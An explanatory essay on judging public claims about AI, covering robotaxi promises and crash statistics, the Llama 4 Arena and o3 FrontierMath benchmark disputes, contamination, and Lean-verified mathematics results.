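Unlike Watson, driverless cars run on public streets, where strangers can film them and regulators can demand crash reports, so outsiders have had more evidence about these cars than about most AI systems. But several of the best-known numbers were misleading.

### The promises

"Driverless" here means that nobody aboard has to be ready to take over. If a person has to keep watching the road, the car has only driver assistance, no matter how much of the driving the software does.

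| Who and when | Promise | For when | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2015 | Project head Chris Urmson wanted his 11-year-old son never to need a driving licence | About late 2019 | A small service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals, for ride services | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
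| Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human touching the controls | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| General Motors, owner of Cruise, November 2017 | A large robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | No service; paid driverless rides began in 2022 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | No robotaxis |
| Waymo, September 2024 | Rides through Uber in Austin and Atlanta | Early 2025 | Austin opened in March 2025, Atlanta in June |
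| Tesla, July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Robotaxis in Austin only |

Urmson's promise was the least formal of the early ones and came closest to being kept. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. It opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The promise about Austin and Atlanta was much easier to keep, because Waymo was already running the same service elsewhere.

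By the end of 2020, outsiders could see that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had missed two dates he had set, which gave them good reason to doubt his next one. Carscoops reported in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis still operated only in Austin. But it would have been a mistake to doubt Waymo as much, because by late 2020 it had paying customers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

### Tesla's 2016 video

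In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving from a house to the company's offices, stopping at traffic lights and parking itself. The video opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Musk promoted the video on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself".

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained under oath in July 2022 how the company had made its video promoting self-driving. He testified in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) says this was the first time a Tesla employee had confirmed the details.

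KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* describes testimony about several facts that viewers of the video were not told. The car was not using technology that Tesla had deployed, and Tesla's system at the time could not stop at a red light or pull away at a green one. For the video, engineers had made a three-dimensional map of the route in advance. Human drivers took over during practice runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself.

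Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy. The Drive reports that Musk had told staff the publicity would present it that way, but the opening text used only the present tense. Tesla had presented a forecast as an existing capability. As with the 1954 translation demonstration, the makers had prepared the system for the exact material the audience would see. The filmed run may well have needed no human help, but viewers couldn't tell how many attempts had failed.

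Within months, public records gave a much less flattering picture. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their test miles and disengagements, which are when the software gives up control or the test driver takes over for safety. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles of testing in October and November 2016, about one every three miles. Waymo reported 124 in about 636,000 miles that year, or one every 5,100 miles.

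### What the public numbers leave out

A gap that large was informative, but smaller differences between disengagement rates were not. For 2019, Cruise reported one disengagement every 12,221 miles and Waymo one every 13,219. Baidu, a Chinese company which tested far less in California, beat both with one every 18,050 miles, a rate based on only six disengagements. Companies choose where to test and have some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report. A firm can improve its rate by driving on easier streets or by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which may be dangerous.

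The reports also omit driver assistance. Tesla has mostly developed its software in customers' cars, whose drivers remain responsible. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes that Tesla had logged only 562 California test miles since 2016, while Waymo drove more than 13 million before getting its commercial driverless permit.

Waymo used a more informative method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Each time a test driver took over, the company simulated what would have happened otherwise, and it counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones. This distinguishes needless takeovers from those that prevented a crash, but outsiders have to trust the company's simulator.

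Cruise and Waymo had almost equal disengagement rates, but their crash rates differed widely once they took the drivers out. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles in San Francisco. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in its later service. These early figures came from about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

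Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, but the size of the gap depends on the human benchmark. Uber drivers in the city had 15.5 reported crashes per million miles, about a quarter of Cruise's rate. In a study that Cruise published, human ride-hail drivers had 50.5, partly because the study included minor bumps that drivers rarely report. Cruise's rate was only 16% to 27% higher than that.

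Raw crash counts are an even worse measure of safety, because they rise as a fleet grows. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its crash rate per mile had fallen.

The number of miles a company has driven doesn't show how well its cars drive. In July 2026 Tesla announced more than 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the car and "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Human drivers in Austin have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, by the estimate Waymo uses, so they would average about 1.2 over 380,000 miles and have none almost 30% of the time. Even if "notable" covers every injury, Tesla's record was therefore weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers.

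### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company needs an enormous number of miles before their absence means much. Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash on every mile. The probability of no fatal crash in *n* miles is then:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>

If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is *p* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n* per mile. If the true rate were higher, the chance of such a record would be less than 5%.

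In 2016 RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

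Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 with no fatal crash. The upper bound on their fatal crash rate is therefore 3 ÷ 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was thus compatible with a rate almost three times the human one. To rule out a rate above the human one, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. This is half of RAND's figure, mainly because Teoh and colleagues count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash and leave out freeways, which are safer per mile.

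Waymo has since passed 136 million miles, but not without being involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo was not to blame, but crash comparisons usually count every vehicle involved, whoever is at fault. At the human rate above, Waymo's cars would be expected to have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles they had driven by June 2026. Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence only if they had been in no more than one. The company says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

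The formula also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that each software update or change in where the cars drive could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of its total. The reply is reasonable for judging Waymo's overall record, but a bad update could still go unnoticed for a while in an average over many years.

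### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to assess crashes that cause injuries but seldom deaths. Its website reports results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
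|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 180 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's own staff did this analysis, though they had published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The company has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and it offers the underlying data for download. Outside researchers can therefore recalculate the rates, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

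Teoh and colleagues did an independent analysis at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They had to account for differences in how crashes are reported. Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even quite serious crashes to the police. If one simply divides Waymo's 372 driverless incidents by its 50 million miles, its cars appear to crash about 80% more often than human drivers.

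The three researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found that 64 of the 372 met that standard. Based on those 64, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

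Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was unimpressed and pointed out that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The result does depend heavily on the researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable. They tried to check those judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of the rest.

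The agreement with Waymo's own analysis is more reassuring, because the two teams used very different baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Yet the two teams found almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. Both estimates would have to be badly wrong for Waymo's cars to be as dangerous as human drivers.

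Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so they contain fewer people to injure. Almost half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not a car is occupied, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to use for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different one. David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Fortune (2026), says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. If he means an average driver, the evidence against that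 view is strong, but he has a point about professionals, for whom Waymo says no suitable public data exist. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covers part of the gap. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, even compared with cars from 2018 to 2021.

None of these results covers snow or freeways. They also apply only to Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate its crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crashes each company's cars have, but that method can't show how often they crash.

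### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in every car. The fleet had nine reported crashes between July and November, according to Carscoops, and drove roughly 500,000 miles. People crash about once every 200,000 miles, by an estimate that includes unreported crashes. At that rate, the fleet would be expected to have two or three crashes, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 900. EVXL estimated that Tesla did between 3.5 and 8 times worse than human drivers, depending on the baseline.

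Part of the gap may have come from counting trivial bumps. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information, so outsiders could not check this as the IIHS researchers had for Waymo. Tesla's better-known safety figure, one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, does not show how safe the software is on its own, because a human driver was there to correct it.

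The service then grew quickly. Tesla reported a million unsupervised miles in early September 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In October it published a safety report on its driverless fleet. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, gives the total as 4.99 million kilometres, or 3.1 million miles, with no injuries. Human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance. If both figures are right, then by the 3/*n* rule Tesla's injury rate is at most a third of the human rate, which would be a real achievement.

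The zero may depend on what Tesla counts as an injury. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a federal report from Dallas about a self-driving Tesla that hit a pothole in September. One of its two passengers said they had sought medical care. It isn't clear whether the car belonged to the fleet in the safety report. But Waymo includes alleged injuries, so a fair comparison would have to include Tesla's too.

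Later figures are harder to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in two months for Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, but the crash rate can't be calculated without the model's mileage. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis of federal data, finds that the robotaxis' crashes have grown faster than their miles. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included miles with a supervisor aboard.

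Musk has claimed victory over Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000, nearly six years after Musk's deadline for a million. By then Ford and General Motors had abandoned their robotaxi plans, and people in Phoenix had been hailing Waymo's driverless cars for six years. In 2016 these companies were all promising much the same thing, and someone who trusted or dismissed them as a group would have been badly wrong about at least one. The early disengagement reports put Waymo far ahead of Tesla, and from 2020 anyone in Phoenix could check whether anyone was in the driver's seat.

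## Benchmark scores for o3 and Llama 4, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can watch a robotaxi drive, but they learn about a language model mostly from its test scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 Meta announced a score for its Llama 4 Maverick model that put it second on the most closely watched ranking of chatbots. Both scores were genuine, but each company released a different version of its model from the one that earned the score.

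### Ranking chatbots by vote

Meta's score came from Chatbot Arena, a website, now called Arena, that university researchers launched in 2023. A visitor enters a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead looks for the set of ratings, *R*, that best fits all the votes, assuming that model A beats model B with probability:

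P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins only about 51%. Small gaps near the top of the ranking therefore matter very little to someone choosing a chatbot.

Visitors keep bringing new questions, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. But they vote for the answer they prefer, and often can't tell whether it is correct. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that rankings based on these votes measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. That seems too strong, since people also prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. Still, a company can train a model to please voters.

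### The two Mavericks

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised the ratio of performance to cost of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena ran the Arena site, whose scale resembles the Elo rating system used in chess. Anyone could download Maverick, but not the experimental version. Meta had apparently combined Maverick's cost with the experimental version's score, so the ratio didn't describe either model.

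People who tried the released model noticed that it behaved very differently from the one on Arena. *Llama 4*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, traced the difference to one phrase in Meta's post and called the results "fake". That word goes too far, because people did prefer a real model's answers, but the complaint that Meta had withheld the model behind its main result was fair.

LMArena agreed that Meta had not been clear enough. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers, and added the downloadable version to the site. Wiggers, in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, reports that the downloadable version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini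 1.5 Pro. Skila AI, a news site, puts it in 32nd place.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times that the model's scores were "fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get higher scores. If so, no single model earned all the scores Meta published. LeCun was leaving Meta to found a start-up when he made the criticism, which is a reason for some caution, but his account matches Meta's own wording about Arena.

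### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried many versions on Arena before the release. They combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Those records left out models that companies were testing under code names, so the researchers also ran about 150 contests a day and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, with names such as "goose" and "falcon", as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon.

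A company could look at the scores of all its variants, publish the best and withdraw the rest. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point gap was noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that is allowed to choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

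The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy for favoured companies and found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena replies that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier rules had not made this obvious.

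### How much the best score exaggerates

If a company tests ten equally good variants, their scores will still differ because each depends on a limited sample of votes. Each variant has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard deviations above its true value, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a chance error. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.933<sup>10</sup>, or about 50%. On average, the best of ten scores about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 about 2.0.

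After *n* votes on a model, the standard deviation of its Arena rating is about 347/√*n* points when it faces opponents of similar strength. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. If every variant is equally good, the exaggeration is then:

| Variants tested | Best score above true value, in standard deviations | In Arena points | Apparent win rate against an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
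| 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 51.4% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 | 51.8% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 14 | 52.1% |

Luck on this scale can reorder models with similar scores, which may make headlines if one of them moves into first place. It can't explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd, so voters must have liked one of its two versions more than the other.

The published estimates of the exaggeration vary far more than the figures in this table. In a summary of their findings, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but elsewhere in the same paper they report about 50 points from twenty. These can't both describe the same simulation, because more variants should give a larger gain. The result depends almost entirely on how much the variants are assumed to differ. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about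 65 points, while a gain of 50 from twenty requires only 27.

LMArena also objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for identical variants, using a formula that somewhat overstates the average at these numbers. An exact calculation gives about 14, so the two sides disagree little about the size of the gain from luck.

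Real differences between variants matter much more. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and about 4 are luck. If the site rates the chosen variant again using only new votes, the luck disappears and the 38 points remain, because the new votes played no part in the choice.

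Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain as a bias, because a company with weaker models can overtake one with stronger models by making more attempts. LMArena answers that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. For an ordinary user, LMArena has the better argument, provided that the company releases the variant it tested, which Meta didn't do, and that Arena's votes are a fair guide to quality.

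The second condition is also doubtful. Companies that serve their models through their own systems receive every question Arena's visitors put to those models, and many of the questions recur from month to month. Singh and colleagues tested how much training on such questions helps by varying the share of Arena data in a model's training mix. When they raised it from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed, from 66.5% to 65.9%, which shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without becoming more knowledgeable. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment can't show how many human votes the training would win.

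### o3 and FrontierMath

When OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, it reported that the model had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark on which earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath in 2024 with more than 60 mathematicians. They wrote original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days, with answers a computer could check. They kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn them from the web.

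Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until around that date, and few people noticed until a post on the internet forum LessWrong in January 2025. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised for the lack of openness and said that the contract had restricted what Epoch could say before o3's launch. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

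FrontierMath had therefore been hidden from everyone except OpenAI, the company announcing the record. This doesn't mean that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. Even a company that keeps its promise not to train on the questions can use them to choose which model and settings to present. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, which is a useful but small check. A model that can solve 10% of such problems would solve five of the 50 on average, but could easily solve anywhere from one to nine by chance.

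OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured its score at about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, a better harness, or a different set of problems, since Epoch's test had grown from 180 problems to 290. The change in problems can't fully explain the gap if the larger set included the smaller one. Solving 25% of 180 problems means solving about 45, which would be almost 16% of 290 even if the model failed every added problem.

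The released o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat and use in products, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure close to Epoch's later result, although the company emphasized the higher one. OpenAI was more open than the headlines implied, but a customer who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of Epoch's problems would have been disappointed.

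The drop is weak evidence against cheating. If o3 had memorised the solutions, the released version would probably have kept some of that advantage.

AI was improving quickly at mathematics, which anyone who dismissed o3's 25% score as a trick would have missed. By 2026 OpenAI's models had moved from problems with known answers to open ones, including the Navier–Stokes problem. The o3 score and Llama 4's place in the ranking are now only of historical interest. Quanta Magazine wrote in October 2026 that new benchmarks for models such as GPT-6 Astra "get created and solved with clockwork regularity".

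### Contamination and test settings

Companies can expose a model to test questions by accident. They train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which contains many published benchmarks and discussions of their answers. If test questions or answers get into the training data, the score comes out too high. Outsiders can rarely rule out this problem, called contamination, because they can't search the training data and depend on what companies publish about its overlap with the tests.

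One way to look for contamination is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject does little to help a model guess the examiner's exact wording, so a model that often succeeds has probably seen the question. Landgrebe and Smith report that some commercial models succeeded at this. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable for every type of contamination. A search for exact copies, for example, would miss reworded or translated questions that the model had read.

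The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models had reached about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the company found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. It also examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs.

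Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, and faulty tests make it look worse. The 59.4% covers only problems the model had trouble solving, so it can't be applied to the rest of the benchmark.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models can't have found on the web, and leading models scored only about 23% when it appeared. But its tasks are also longer and harder, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to contamination. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, attribute high benchmark scores in general to contamination. Their evidence doesn't support this. It shows only that a particular score may be too high, and a model that proves a previously unproved theorem can't have copied the proof from its training data.

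Test settings can change a score as much as contamination can. Changing the harness alone moved Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis after the company began accepting another way of writing multiple-choice answers. The model had not changed, so a sceptic who trusted the first independent result would have underrated it.

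### Hardt's defence of flawed benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of the usual complaints about benchmarks, but argues that machine learning has advanced mainly through them. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test questions away. Instead, they put the questions on the internet and competed on the same ones for years, which should have produced models that were good at little else.

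Hardt's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat the other methods on it by a wide margin and started the present boom in deep learning. Researchers later built a very different collection, ImageNot, from messy web data and retrained the important ImageNet models on it from scratch. The models' scores changed, but their order stayed the same. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's ranking of models is usually more trustworthy than their scores.

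That advice is useful to outsiders, but Hardt explains that it applies less well to language models. The ImageNet competitors all used the same training photographs. Companies now choose their own training data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more on the kind of task in the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same relevant examples just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. This is fairer, but outsiders can do it only if the company lets them train its model.

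Combining many tests into one ranking creates a further problem, similar to one in elections. Adding weak models to a popular combined benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones, even though the strong models are the same. Qualified judges also become scarce as models become more capable than the people who mark their answers. Using models as judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to favour their own answers. When the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

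Hardt also admits that people observed the success of benchmarks in hindsight, and that no theory predicted it. His argument is a good reason to believe that rising scores over many years reflected real progress, but a much weaker reason to believe one company's score on the day it launches a product.

### What testers changed in 2026

Arena's current rules address what Meta did. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires a company that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the tested model from the ranking until it can test the right one. The company must also release the model within two weeks of the score.

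When a company has first tested a model anonymously, Arena also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. This corrects for lucky scores, provided the final rating gives the new votes enough weight. Arena now keeps a public list of models it has retired from the contests. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, while the official list named only 47.

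Other testers have moved to private questions, as in SWE-bench Pro, or to paid jobs. But good tests are still hard to make. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote that companies know much more clearly how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful tests of the best models.

Arena did not adopt the most important recommendation from Singh and colleagues, to publish the score of every variant a company tests. They also suggested a limit of about three variants at a time, but companies may still test as many as Arena has room for. Companies may also withdraw any variant before release, and the rules do not require them to tell the public how many they tested.

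## AI companies' mathematics claims, 2025 to 2026

A proof should be easier to judge than a benchmark score, because its validity doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it, and a mathematician can check it without access to the model. Even so, in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced a mathematical breakthrough that hadn't happened. A year later, AI companies were backing many of their claims with proofs that outsiders could check by computer. One of these proofs settled the most famous open problem in mathematics, and outsiders confirmed it in about a day.

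### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of the hundreds of mathematics problems posed by Paul Erdős are open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

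Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about them. His website called a problem "open" if, in his words, "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (Fortune, 2025). Weil deleted his post within a few days at most, since the blunder dated from the weekend and Fortune ran the story on Monday 20 October.

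Bloom could correct the claim quickly because it was about his own list and he didn't need access to GPT-5 to check it. Rivals such as Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spread the news by mocking OpenAI. A non-specialist could have noticed that Sellke's "listed as open" had become Weil's "previously unsolved", but probably wouldn't have known why the difference mattered.

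Some commentators then made the opposite mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated the episode as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". But the episode was very weak evidence about what the next models could prove. Weil had misdescribed what GPT-5 did, but it was still useful to find papers that the keeper of the list had missed. Three months later, people working with AI had proved Erdős problems that really had been open, according to the timeline published by Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

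### Better evidence in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about another Erdős problem. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that this time the company also published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Bloom. Bloom's support was especially good evidence because he had publicly corrected the company seven months earlier. Non-specialists still had to trust experts whose remarks OpenAI had chosen to publish.

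On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, each with a proof in Lean. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post by the company noze, puts the stated computing cost at about $2,000 for all ten. noze admitted it had no standing to judge the mathematics, but it could still explain what the Lean proofs added.

Two larger announcements followed in September. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that on 4 September Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic translated the proof into Lean, which took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. On 8 September OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result together with a Lean proof. Hales describes the result as "blowup with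 forcing", meaning that the equations break down for a fluid pushed by an outside force. A formal statement of the result has to include that force, which the summary "OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes" omits.

### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first writes the statement that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, there is a whole number *k* such that *a* + *b* = 2*k*. They then write a proof that sets *k* = *m* + *n* and cites the rule that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A small program called the kernel checks that Lean already has this rule, that it applies here, and that nothing is left to prove. The kernel would reject the proof if it set *k* = *m* + 2*n* instead.

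A research proof can have millions of steps, but Lean's kernel checks each one in the same mechanical way. The result doesn't depend on whether the author is a famous professor, a stranger or an AI system, so the reader doesn't need to trust the author or even follow the argument. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and thinks what mathematicians love most about it is that they can work together "even with people that they never met before".

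Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Human experts check what goes into it.

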